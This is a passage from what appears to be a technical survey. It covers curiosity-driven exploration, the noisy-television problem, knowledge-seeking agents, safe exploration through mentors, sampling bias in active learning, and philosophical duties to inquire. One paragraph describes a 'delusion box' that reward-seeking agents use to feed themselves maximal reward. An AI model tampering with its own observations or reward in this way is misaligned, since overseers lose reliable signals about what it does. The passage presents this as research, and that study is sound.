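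The 25% limit is a choice, like Wald's 5%, and Wu and Rus do not derive it from the harm of a wrong diagnosis. They contrast their method with Foo and Chang's 2026 method, which weighs the expected loss from a wrong decision against the cost of the next test. Foo and Chang's method works backwards from the last stage, as Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick did. It gives a reason for stopping at a particular point, but does not guarantee a limit on how often the resulting diagnoses are wrong.

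## Curiosity rewards and agents that cannot stop looking, from 1991

An optimistic bandit agent gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried, so it has to count its tries. Counting helps little when an agent sees the world through a camera or a game screen, because it almost never sees the same picture twice. Rewards are often rare for such agents too. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put simulated agents in a maze of nine rooms, with a single reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on this reward alone never found it in any trial, so they had nothing to learn from.

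One remedy is to add an internal reward for meeting something new. The agent then learns to maximise

r = rᵉ + β rⁱ,

where rᵉ is the reward from the task, rⁱ is the internal reward and β sets how much novelty counts. With an internal reward, the agents in the maze typically learned to reach the goal every time.

### Rewarding prediction errors

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its own prediction errors. The agent trains a model to predict its next observation and earns a reward when the prediction is wrong. The model makes large errors in unfamiliar places, so the agent seeks them out. As the model learns a place, the reward there fades and the agent moves on.

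Burda and colleagues used this version of the reward:

rⁱ = ‖ f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁) ‖²

Here xₜ is what the agent sees now, aₜ is the action it takes and xₜ₊₁ is what it sees next. The function φ turns a picture into a shorter list of numbers, called features. The model f predicts the features of the next picture from the current picture and the action. The reward is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual features, with no term for the task.

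The choice of φ determines which prediction errors earn a reward. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the agent is rewarded for every flicker it fails to predict. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced a curiosity module that learns φ by training a network on a separate task, which is to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. Only the parts of the image that the agent's actions affect help with this task, so the features tend to leave out things like drifting clouds.

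Burda and colleagues tested curiosity without any task reward in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. They withheld the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can often score well just by staying alive. The curious agent outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games with Pathak's features, and in 70% with features from a network of fixed random weights. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels. It avoided dying only because death sent it back to the start, which it could already predict.

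These results show that novelty can be a good guide to what is useful. Burda and colleagues suggest this is because game designers arrange their games so that players who keep finding new things also make progress. But the curious agent did worse than random play in some games, so novelty is not always a good guide, even in games.

### The noisy television

Prediction errors have two sources. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, separate the part that comes from randomness in the world from the part that comes from the model's limited data. Suppose an agent predicts whether a fair coin will land heads (1) or tails (0), and its prediction is the average of the tosses so far. After ten tosses, its squared error on the next one averages 0.275. Of this, 0.25 is irreducible uncertainty, because even the perfect prediction of 0.5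 misses by 0.5 every time. The other 0.025 is reducible uncertainty, which more data would remove. After 1,000 tosses the reducible part has fallen to 0.00025 and the irreducible part is still 0.25. (Researchers also call these epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.)

A curious agent should seek the part of its prediction error that learning can reduce, but it can observe only the total error. If the agent is rewarded for its total error, tossing a coin therefore stays rewarding forever. The usual example is a television that shows random static. The agent can never learn to predict the next picture, so it keeps watching.

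The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so every toss of a fair coin gives one bit of surprise. If the agent already knows that the coin is fair, a toss does not change its beliefs about the coin, so the information gain is zero. If it starts out treating every rate of heads as equally likely, the first toss has an expected information gain of 0.28 bits. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the expected information gain from the next toss is 0.007 bits, though its surprise is still one bit.

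Burda and colleagues had not seen the problem in their experiments on games, so they tested for it by adding a television to their maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Pathak's features did not prevent this, because the agent's own action changed the picture, so the features should keep it. Burda and colleagues add that a predictable world can cause the same trouble if the model is too weak to learn it or the agent sees too little of it.

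### Random network distillation

Later in 2018, Burda, Edwards and colleagues, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the prediction of the next picture with the prediction of an output that contains no randomness. A neural network with fixed random weights, the target, turns the current picture into a list of meaningless numbers, and the same picture always gives the same list. A second network, the predictor, trains on the pictures the agent has seen to reproduce the target's list. The internal reward is the predictor's error. This error measures novelty because the predictor tends to match the target on pictures like those it has trained on and to miss on unfamiliar ones.

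The researchers tested this on six Atari games with rare rewards. The best known is Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of moves apart and an agent that moves at random leaves the first room about once in several million steps. The table gives average final scores in four of the games.

| Game | No internal reward | Reward for errors about the next picture | Random network distillation | Average human |
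|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next frame ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game program sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent near the boundary could not predict whether its next step would take it across. The resulting prediction errors kept earning it rewards, as a noisy television would.

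Once the agent with random network distillation had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The agent also seldom finished the first level, which requires saving keys for two final doors instead of using them on doors that give an immediate reward.

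In 2020 Agent57, a DeepMind program that used random network distillation as one component, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, but the problem of noise remained.

### Testing the repairs

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, compared several repairs. One is to train an ensemble, a group of models, and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. Models that have seen enough coin tosses all predict about 0.5, so their disagreement fades even though their errors do not. Another is their own method, which predicts the noise. A model gives both an expected next picture and an expected squared error, and the reward is

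rⁱ = ‖ xₜ₊₁ − μ ‖² − η σ²,

where μ is the predicted picture, σ² is the error the model expects from noise, and η sets how much of it to subtract. For the fair coin, the error is 0.25, the model learns to expect 0.25, and with η = 1 the reward is zero.

The first test used small grid worlds with four or six rooms. One otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's next view with random values. Agents rewarded for plain prediction errors explored far fewer positions once this action was available. Random network distillation also did badly, but ensembles and noise prediction kept working.

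The researchers then gave agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders a similar action, which replaced the next picture with random photographs. The agents learned from internal rewards alone. This time ensembles also did badly, as did random network distillation and Pathak's features, and only noise prediction still worked well.

It is surprising that random network distillation gets stuck, since each picture has a definite answer for it to predict. But a screen that never repeats itself keeps supplying new pictures on which the predictor has not trained. Mavor-Parker and colleagues think that ensembles fail for a related reason, because their estimate of reducible uncertainty breaks down when the trap contains many different pictures. In principle the ensemble's models would come to agree, but the agent can waste its training time before they do.

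Noise prediction depends on a number λ, which sets the training penalty for predicting a lot of noise. If the true squared error is 0.25, the training formula is at its best when σ² = 0.25/λ. With λ = 10, the model predicts only 0.025, so the agent receives a reward of 0.225 per toss forever. In Super Mario Bros., the setting that got farthest without added noise used λ = 10. It reached a distance of 1,092 without the noise and only 451 with it. In the grid worlds, even λ = 1 was too high. The agent found 85 positions without the noise and 5 with it, while with λ = 0.1 it found 100 and 92. Someone who does not know how noisy the world is cannot be sure of choosing λ well. A model can also predict too much noise and treat something learnable as static.

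Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a natural trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the banks move to random places whenever the player's car leaves the maze and re-enters it. An agent using Pathak's module kept driving in and out and dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. Adding noise prediction to the same module stopped this behavior.

### Rewarding progress

Schmidhuber had seen the problem with noise in 1991 and proposed, in a second paper that year, to reward the agent when its errors shrink instead of when they are large. The idea was hard to use with large networks because it requires comparing a model with its earlier self. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid keeping the earlier model. They train a second network to predict how large the previous model's error would have been in a given situation, and the reward is

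rⁱ = (expected log error of the previous model) − (log error of the current model).

If the model's error in a corridor falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. For the fair coin, the error averages 0.25 both before and after, so the reward is zero. Calculating the reward doesn't require estimating how much of the error is noise.

Hou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. This is weaker than their description of the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, which means that more of one implies more of the other. The proof also assumes simple bell-shaped noise, so the evidence for the method on harder problems comes from experiments.

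In one experiment, each agent drives a car on a simulated hill and has an extra control that replaces what it sees with random numbers. The table shows how much of the space of positions and speeds each agent covered, averaged over five runs.

| Internal reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
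| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Noise prediction | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Pathak's module | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced learning progress's coverage the least, but ensembles covered more when there was no noise. With noise, learning progress led ensembles by less than the spread between its own runs (about 15 points), so five runs are too few to tell which is better. In a three-dimensional maze, learning progress covered 7.6% more positions than the next best method, averaged over three settings, but another method did best in the setting without noise.

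Noise prediction performed best in its inventors' 2022 tests but lost 60% of its coverage in the 2025 test. Researchers usually tune their own method carefully and choose the test, so the 2025 results need independent confirmation. Hou and colleagues themselves call exploration in the presence of noise an open problem.

### Agents whose only goal is knowledge

While engineers were adding curiosity to agents with tasks, theorists studied agents that sought only knowledge. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) defined an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely, which it does by choosing the actions whose outcomes it is most unsure about. This works well in a world without randomness, where ignorance is the only source of uncertainty. It fails in a world with randomness, as Orseau acknowledged in the MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*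 (2013), saying that the agent may "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed an agent that seeks information gain instead of uncertain outcomes. It holds a belief over possible worlds, some of which contain randomness, and seeks observations that will change this belief. They proved that it does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the results of actions it never takes. The software demonstration *AIXIjs* (2017) compares agents in a grid world with a source of noise next to the starting square. Agents that seek uncertain outcomes stop there and watch, while the agent that seeks information gain ignores the noise and explores.

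Seeking knowledge also protects an agent from some kinds of self-deception. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, describes a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter what it observes. A reward-seeking agent can use the box to show itself the highest reward, and a prediction-seeking agent can show itself something easy to predict, so neither needs the outside world. A knowledge-seeking agent has no such use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself.

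This works only if the agent can hold and update beliefs over every world that a computer could simulate, which is impossible in practice. The ensembles and error models in the previous experiments approximate this with less computation.

### Knowledge that bears on no decision

Even an exact measure of information gain does not solve the whole problem, because it does not measure how useful the information is. A printed page of 1,000 random digits isn't noise, since the digits stay the same at every reading and an agent can memorise them. Reading the page yields 3,322 bits, while reading a sign that shows which of two doors hides a prize yields one bit. The table compares the three measures for an agent that must open one door to win a prize of 10.

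| Action | Surprise | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin the agent knows to be fair | 1 bit every time | 0 | 0 |
| Read the page of digits for the first time | 3,322 bits | 3,322 bits | 0 |
| Read the sign | 1 bit | 1 bit | 5 |

An agent rewarded for information gain reads the page of digits before doing its task. Rewarding learning progress has the same fault, since the agent's errors about the page shrink as it memorises the digits. Entropy bonuses in planners share this fault, and it can also arise when choosing which data to label. In a small world it only delays the task, because the agent eventually runs out of facts to learn. In a large world, there can be more learnable but useless facts than the agent has time to learn.

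Rewarding the agent for the value of information instead would fix this, but the agent would need to know its task and plan over its beliefs, which is infeasible except in small problems. An agent that has never found a reward in a maze cannot yet work out which facts will help it. Curiosity is most defensible in such cases, because it substitutes for a calculation the agent cannot do.

Active inference, a theory of behaviour that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, puts the two motives in one formula. The agent describes its goals as a probability distribution over outcomes, with the outcomes it wants most given the highest probabilities. It then chooses the plan with the highest

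expected information gain about the hidden state + expected log probability of the outcomes.

When the agent is unsure, the first term can dominate and the agent investigates, but that term shrinks as the agent becomes sure, and it then pursues its goals. The balance depends on how strongly the probabilities favour one outcome. If an agent gives "fed" a probability of 0.9 and "hungry" 0.1, being fed is worth log 9 = 2.20 more than being hungry. One bit of information is worth log 2 = 0.69, so the agent would accept a drop of up to 31 percentage points in its chance of eating to find out how a covered coin had landed, even if the result affected nothing else. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it would accept a drop of up to 15 points.

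The noisy-television problem can occur here too. If the agent counts the coin's face as part of the hidden state, each toss creates a new fact to learn, and seeing the result yields one bit every time. An information-gain reward avoids this problem only when the agent seeks information about how the world works, not about every detail of its current state.

Active inference often scores fixed sequences of actions, which do not change with what the agent observes. The usual defence of the information term is that it stands in for the benefit of adapting to those observations. An agent that plans over beliefs already counts that benefit, so the term gives it an extra reward for knowledge that may have no use.

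### The danger of trying everything

Too much curiosity wastes time in the examples so far, but in a dangerous world it can also be fatal. Most theory of learning agents assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from its current position. This is a modest requirement, because an agent in a trap only has to do as well as is possible there.

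Cohen and colleagues first show that such an agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it keeps finding itself at a cliff edge but never jumps again after surviving seven jumps. Now imagine a second world that matches the first except that the eighth jump brings the highest possible reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so it never makes the eighth jump and misses the best policy in the second world. This contradicts the claim that it is optimal in every world. The argument applies to any plan that a computer could carry out, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. It assumes that the agent's true world does not already give it nearly the highest reward forever, since otherwise it would have no reason to look for anything better.

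If each jump has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is below 0.7%, and its chance of surviving endless jumps is zero. So with probability 1 the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call losing that ability incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that could not reach any harmful state would have lost much of its ability to act. The theorem covers agents that explore by information gain and a version of Thompson sampling for general worlds.

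The result is about unlimited time and does not predict when the disaster will happen. It also depends on the agent treating every computable world as possible. An agent that starts out certain that the eighth jump is no better than the others has no reason to make it, but it loses the guarantee of learning the best policy in every world.

An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs can stop exploring. In Cohen and colleagues' example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on, with probability 0.5 that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.59 per step on average, so the agent should explore. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the date will never come is 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent settles for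 0.5, as Rothschild's seller might settle for a worse price. This may be a mistake, but Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable when exploring is dangerous.

Their alternative, an agent called Mentee, never explores by itself. It hands control to a mentor, such as a human pilot, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that in the long run Mentee gets at least as much reward as its mentor and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero. Mentee is not guaranteed to find the best possible policy, and its safety depends on the mentor avoiding the fatal action, even when the mentor doesn't recognise the danger.

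## Active learning and the bias of chosen data, from 1992

Cohen and colleagues' Mentee hands over control when it expects to learn from watching. In active learning, a program gathers information in a simpler way, by choosing which examples a person should label. A hospital may have 100,000 unread scans and a radiologist with time to label 500. The usual approach is to pick 500 at random and train a classifier (a program that assigns labels) on them. An active learner picks a few, trains on them once they are labeled, and uses the trained classifier to pick the next few. In 1992 the British physicist David MacKay treated this choice as a problem of expected information gain, and Farquhar (2022) still uses that interpretation in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*.

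### Finding a cut-off

Suppose examples are points on a line, negative to the left of an unknown cut-off and positive to the right. To misclassify at most 1% of cases, a learner needs labels for about 100 randomly chosen points, because on average about 1% of the data then lies between the cut-off and the nearest labelled point on each side.

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes a way to find the cut-off with fewer labels. The learner collects 100 unlabelled points, asks for the label of the middle one, and discards the half that cannot contain the cut-off. It repeats this on the remaining points, so seven labels are enough. For an error of one in a million, this binary search needs about 20 labels, while labelling random points needs about a million.

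Instead of searching, the learner can take the 100 points in random order and request a label only when the cut-offs that fit the labels so far would give the point different labels. If the cut-off is near the middle, this takes about nine labels on average, because fewer points fall inside the undecided gap as it shrinks.

Noise removes most of this advantage. Suppose the best cut-off misclassifies a share ν of cases, and the learner must get within ε of that error rate. Leaving out constant factors, random choice needs about ν/ε² labels, and on some problems every active learner needs at least ν²/ε². With ν at 10% and ε at 1%, these come to 1,000 and 100 labels, so on those problems active learning can reduce the number of labels about tenfold at best.

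### Rules for choosing the next label

When examples are points on a line, it is obvious which one to ask about, but with scans or messages the learner needs a score to choose. The oldest common rule is uncertainty sampling. With two possible labels, it asks about the example whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. With more than two, the learner can choose the example whose prediction has the highest entropy, or the one with the smallest margin between the probabilities of the two most likely labels.

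Query by committee trains several models on the same labels and requests labels for the examples on which their predictions differ. For a language model, repeating one prompt and measuring how much the answers disagree is a substitute that takes less compute, as the survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025) describes. But answers to an open-ended question can differ even when the model has nothing to learn about it.

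A rule known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), from 2011, measures the expected information gain about which model is right:

BALD score = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of each model's prediction.

The second term removes the irreducible uncertainty. Newer rules measure information about the predictions the learner will have to make. Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues proposed one such rule in 2023, though MacKay had already considered information about a chosen region.

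The table compares the scores, in bits, for a spam filter. The learner has many models that fit its labels equally well. Half of them treat newsletters as probable spam and half do not. They also split over a file format that almost nobody uses, and how a model treats one is independent of how it treats the other.

| Message | Models' probability of spam | Uncertainty | BALD score | Information about a future newsletter |
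|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious spam | 0.99 in all | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Message that people label at random | 0.5 in all | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Newsletter | 0.9 in half, 0.1 in half | 1 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Message in the strange format | 1 in half, 0 in half | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling gives the last three messages the same score, so it can use its whole budget on messages that people label at random, much as a curious agent keeps watching a noisy television. A committee that counts only votes has a milder version of this problem. If half its members give the random message a probability of 0.51 and half give it 0.49, the vote is evenly split, even though the BALD score is only 0.0003.

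BALD ignores noise but favors the outlier, because labeling the strange message would settle a real disagreement between the models, even though the answer affects almost no future prediction. The prediction-based rule in the last column ranks the newsletter first, which is right if the filter will mostly see newsletters. That rule needs a representative sample of future cases, and it can still select queries that improve predictions without changing what anyone does. Both rules also assume that at least one of the models is roughly right, which MacKay thought might be the main weakness of his measures.

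Requesting labels in batches causes a further problem, because the highest-scoring examples are often near copies of one another. Labelling one newsletter yields 0.53 bits, but labelling two of the same kind yields 0.74 rather than 1.06. Batch rules score a whole set at once or add a penalty for similarity. Other methods select examples that cover the pool, such as CoreSet, or that are typical of it, such as TypiClust. BADGE combines uncertainty with variety.

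### A learner that stays wrong

An active learner's labelled examples soon stop resembling the population. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) shows how this sampling bias can leave the learner with a wrong answer however many labels it requests. In the paper's example, the data lie in four groups on a line, and the learner must again choose a single cut-off and count everything to its right as positive.

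| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True label | Errors with the learner's cut-off | Errors with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | Negative | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 5% | Positive | 5% | 0 |
| Third | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive | 0 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 45% | Positive | 0 | 0 |

The learner starts with a few random labels. With ten, there is a 35% chance that all of them come from the two large groups. In that case, the learner places its cut-off halfway between those groups, inside the third group, and requests the label of the point nearest to it. That point and every later one it chooses are in the third group, so the learner finds exactly where that group changes from negative to positive, and its error stays at 5%. The best cut-off, between the first and second groups, has an error of 2.5%, and a learner that kept requesting random labels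 would find it.

Like a greedy bandit agent, this learner never collects the evidence that would correct it, even though its only task is to collect evidence. It has no labels from the second group, but it is confident that the group is negative because one fitted cut-off implies it.

One fix is to judge confidence by all the cut-offs consistent with the labels so far. After the first ten labels, these include every position between the two large groups. They give the second group different labels, so the learner asks for labels there. In the algorithm Dasgupta describes, the learner also fills in the label of any point on which all the remaining cut-offs agree. Its training set then contains every point it has seen, so no group is missing. Keeping track of all the remaining classifiers is difficult when they are more complicated than cut-offs.

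Dasgupta and Hsu's own method groups the unlabelled data into clusters and samples at random within each, requesting more labels in clusters whose labels are mixed. They point out that it can do worse than random choice. Suppose half the data are in a cluster with 5% minority labels and half in a cluster with 50%. The method requests ten times as many labels in the second cluster. If the labels there are pure noise and the first cluster could be split into two pure ones, only 10 of 110 labels are useful, compared with about 55 under random choice.

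### Weighting the labels

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) corrects the bias by weighting the labels. The learner sees points one at a time and requests each label with some probability p, which is higher for points on which the remaining classifiers differ more. It then counts each label it gets 1/p times. Suppose 1,000 points arrive on the line above, about 50 of them from the second group, and the learner requests labels for that group with probability 0.1. It gets about five labels from the group and counts each ten times, so the group has its proper weight of about 50 when the learner fits its cut-off.

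They prove that the learner converges on the best classifier available to it if p never falls below some fixed positive number. If that number is 0.1, the bound allows the learner to need up to 200 times as many labels as random choice would, although their more careful way of setting p is never much worse than random choice. Noise also limits how few labels the learner can use. If the best classifier has an error of 2.5%, the number of labels needed includes a term proportional to 2.5% of all the points the learner sees, and no active method avoids this.

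Weights also make the result more erratic. A point with a 1% chance of selection counts 100 times if the learner picks it. In *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, van Tulder and Loog (2022) built a dataset with two dense clusters inside a ring of outliers with the opposite labels. One type of classifier did consistently worse on the weighted, chosen data than on random data, often because of a single heavily weighted outlier. They found this failure hard to produce on purpose, so it is probably rare.

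Their more general objection is that every active method collects fewer labels in some regions than random choice would. Weighting the data restores the proportions but not the missing detail. A different classifier that depends on those regions can therefore learn more from a random sample, which matters when a dataset will still be used after the model that selected it has been replaced.

### When the bias helps

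The weights above suit a stream of points. More often, the learner has a fixed pool and draws from it without putting anything back. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derive weights for this case. With a pool of N points, of which the learner will label M, the label bought at step m gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q was the probability of drawing that point at that step. If every remaining point was equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. If the learner labels the whole pool, every weight is 1 as well.

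For example, a model makes one error on a pool of ten points, so its true error rate is 10%. A tester chooses one point to label and picks the difficult point, where the error is, with probability 0.5. The plain estimate of the error rate averages 50%. The formula gives that point a weight of 1/(10 × 0.5) = 0.2, so the corrected estimate averages 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.

The correction requires every point to have some chance of being selected. A rule that picks the highest-scoring point can meet this condition by occasionally choosing at random instead. Farquhar and colleagues looked at 15 highly cited papers on active learning for images and found that two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

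They then trained models with and without the weights. The weights clearly improved linear regression, which fit a straight line to curved data. For neural networks with about 80,000 parameters that classified small images, the weights removed the bias from the estimated error but left performance the same or made it slightly worse.

This happens because two errors partly cancel. A flexible model fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error is too low an estimate of its error on new examples. Chosen examples are harder than typical ones, which pushes the estimate up. In one of the image tests the two effects were about the same size, so correcting only for the harder examples left the estimate too low. A straight line can hardly overfit, so there is little underestimation to offset the effect of the harder examples.

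A rigid model, such as the single cut-off, also has to fit one region worse to fit another better, so the proportions of the data determine its answer. A flexible model can fit each region separately and depends less on proportions, but it still needs some labels from each region, which weighting cannot supply. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the correction for evaluating a finished model, as opposed to training one, because overfitting no longer offsets the bias.

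In 1992 MacKay dismissed the bias, as Bayesians dismiss worries about stopping rules, because the learner's reasons for choosing a point are not evidence about its label. Farquhar and colleagues note that this argument assumes the model can represent the truth. In Dasgupta and Hsu's example of points on a line, the model cannot, because no single cut-off fits all four groups.

### Averages from a bandit learner

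The same problem affects anyone who analyses records from a bandit agent. Suppose an option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. An agent tries it once, then tries it a second time only if the first try succeeded. Its recorded average is 0 with probability 0.5, 0.5 with probability 0.25, and 1 with probability 0.25. The expected recorded average is 0.375, although the option's true mean is 0.5.

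The bias arises because the agent leaves a bad start uncorrected, while a good start leads to more trials, which pull the average back down. Each trial still has an even chance of success. Over many agents, the option averages 0.75 successes in 1.5 trials, which is half, as Wald's result about average totals requires, so only the average within each record is biased. Xinkun Nie and colleagues proved in 2018 that the bias is downward for a wide class of bandit algorithms. An agent that instead stops after a success and tries again after a failure, with at most two trials, records an average success rate of 0.625.

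An analyst who compares options by these averages will therefore tend to underrate the ones the agent abandoned. If the agent chose at random with known probabilities, as in Thompson sampling, the analyst can weight each result by one over the probability of the choice that produced it. That removes the bias but makes the estimates erratic for options the agent seldom took. A confidence sequence for each option also avoids the problem.

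### Does choosing still beat random choice?

Large pretrained models change the comparison because they have already learned much before anyone labels data for the new task. Rauch, Wirth and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Active Learning*, compared query rules on ten text-classification tasks. They used seven pretrained language models to turn each text into a fixed list of numbers, and trained only a simple classifier on those numbers. They found no query rule that was best in every case.

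The clearest gain came from the choice of starting set. TypiClust, which picks typical examples from different clusters, usually beat random choice until random choice caught up at about 250 to 300 labels. The advantage lasted longer on a task with 77 kinds of banking question and was marginal on a task with two classes. CoreSet, which picks examples that are far apart, started worse than random choice.

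These results fit a common explanation: a classifier trained on a few labels estimates its own uncertainty poorly, so choosing typical examples is safer at first. Small budgets were also the difficult case in tests on image and tissue data. *BoSS* (2026) reports large differences between selection rules when labels are few and small differences when they are many. In *Benchmarking Active Spot Selection for Cost-Efficient Spatial Transcriptomics* (2026), which tested ways to choose tissue spots for gene measurements, most active rules did worse than random choice with 5% or 10% of the available spots. They did better with 30% or 50%, but the improvement was smaller than the variation in results between parts of the data.

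*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a different task, teaching language models which of two answers a judge prefers. Its active rule picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of answers for which the model's implied preference was strongest. The rule had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each cycle of choosing and training took about 20 times as long.

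The exception was Gemma-2B, a small model that random choice sometimes damaged. When it was trained to give harmless answers, random choice lowered its scores on general tests by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed. The active rule barely changed the scores. Oh and colleagues tested one rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with other AI models as judges. Random choice compares better with active choice when labels cost that little than when a radiologist has to provide them.

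Other recent tests also favour choosing the data. *ConBatch-BAL* (2025) reports that its batch rules, which build on BALD, reached high accuracy in 20–43% fewer rounds than random choice on one dataset and 50–80% fewer on another. In *LLM on a Budget* (2025), a large language model labelled texts for smaller models, and every small model did better with chosen texts than with random ones, though the margins varied widely. *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (2026) finds that, in a simplified mathematical model of fine-tuning, choosing the data reduced error at every noise level tried, and most when the learner had many unlabelled examples for each label it could obtain.

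The ConBatch-BAL figures come from the method's developers, and a single random run is a weak baseline. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) finds that the reported performance of random choice differs by as much as 13% between studies with the same data and settings, which is enough to create or hide a gain. The review therefore recommends repeated random runs. It also says that active rules tend to lose their advantage when there are very few starting labels, batches are large, or future data differ from the pool.

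Because the evidence is mixed, someone with a new task may have to try several rules to find the best one. Labeling data for each rule can take more labels than the best rule saves. *nnActive* (2025) discusses this problem as the "validation paradox".

SelectAL, a 2023 method described in *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026), reduces the problem by testing on labels the learner already has. It removes the roughly 5% of them that a given rule would choose, retrains the model and measures how much performance changes. This takes computing time but no new labels. Lejeune Herman, Suykens and Goos (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Selection with a Transferable Learned Value Model*, instead train a model on past tasks with known labels to predict how much each new label will help. They prove that, for a classifier trained in the standard way, the classifier alone cannot provide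 that estimate. Their method matched or beat specialised rules on average in their own tests, but it needs past tasks that resemble the new one. It also values each batch only for its immediate benefit, so like the one-step agent in the tiger problem, it does not consider how a batch could help decide where to look next.

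## Moral duties to check compared with the formal models, from 2014

A learner that chooses its labels badly mostly wastes its own labeling budget, but a driver who reverses without looking can hurt someone else, and most people think the driver has a duty to look. Pongiglione's *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know* (2021) uses this example and derives the duty to look from the duty not to harm others. The philosopher Gideon Rosen calls such duties "procedural epistemic obligations". On this account, looking behind the car has the same purpose as listening for the tiger, so we should also be able to use the value of information to tell when a person ought to check. In 2014 the philosopher Holly Smith argued that one family of moral theories cannot explain the duty.

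### The layoff case

Smith's argument is about theories in which a person's duties depend on their beliefs. Under such a theory, people must do what they believe will keep their promises, so someone who breaks a promise through an honest mistake has still done their duty.

In *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, Smith (2014) describes Claire, a human resources manager who must lay off either Max or Mina. Justice requires her to lay off the less productive one, but she has no idea who that is. When a manager doesn't know, the second-best solution is to lay off the most recent hire, in this case Max. Claire correctly believes that she can find out by looking into their work first. It seems clear that she ought to do so.

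A moral theory could include a separate duty to gather information, or derive one from other duties, as a duty to leave home by 8:45 derives from a duty to meet someone at the airport at 9:30. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, notes that a separate duty to question all one's beliefs seems to give poor advice, while a duty to reflect to a reasonable degree is too vague to help. In Smith's version of the derived duty, a person has a duty to inquire if and only if they believe that inquiring would lead them to produce the most deontic value, which is the weight of the moral reasons for an act.

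If Claire inquires, she will come to believe that one of the two is less productive, and will therefore have a duty to lay off that person. If she doesn't, she will have a duty to lay off Max. She will do her duty either way, so inquiring is better only if fulfilling the duty she would have after inquiring is worth more than fulfilling the one she would have without it.

Smith denies this by comparing Claire's choice to a promise. Devon can promise to look after Kate's cat or Fred's goldfish, and either owner could easily find someone else. Breaking the promise about the cat would be worse, but that gives Devon no reason to prefer making that promise. Smith concludes that breaking a promise has negative value but keeping one has no positive value of its own. If the same is true of the duties that Claire creates by learning something, both of her options are worth 0 and she has no duty to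 inquire.

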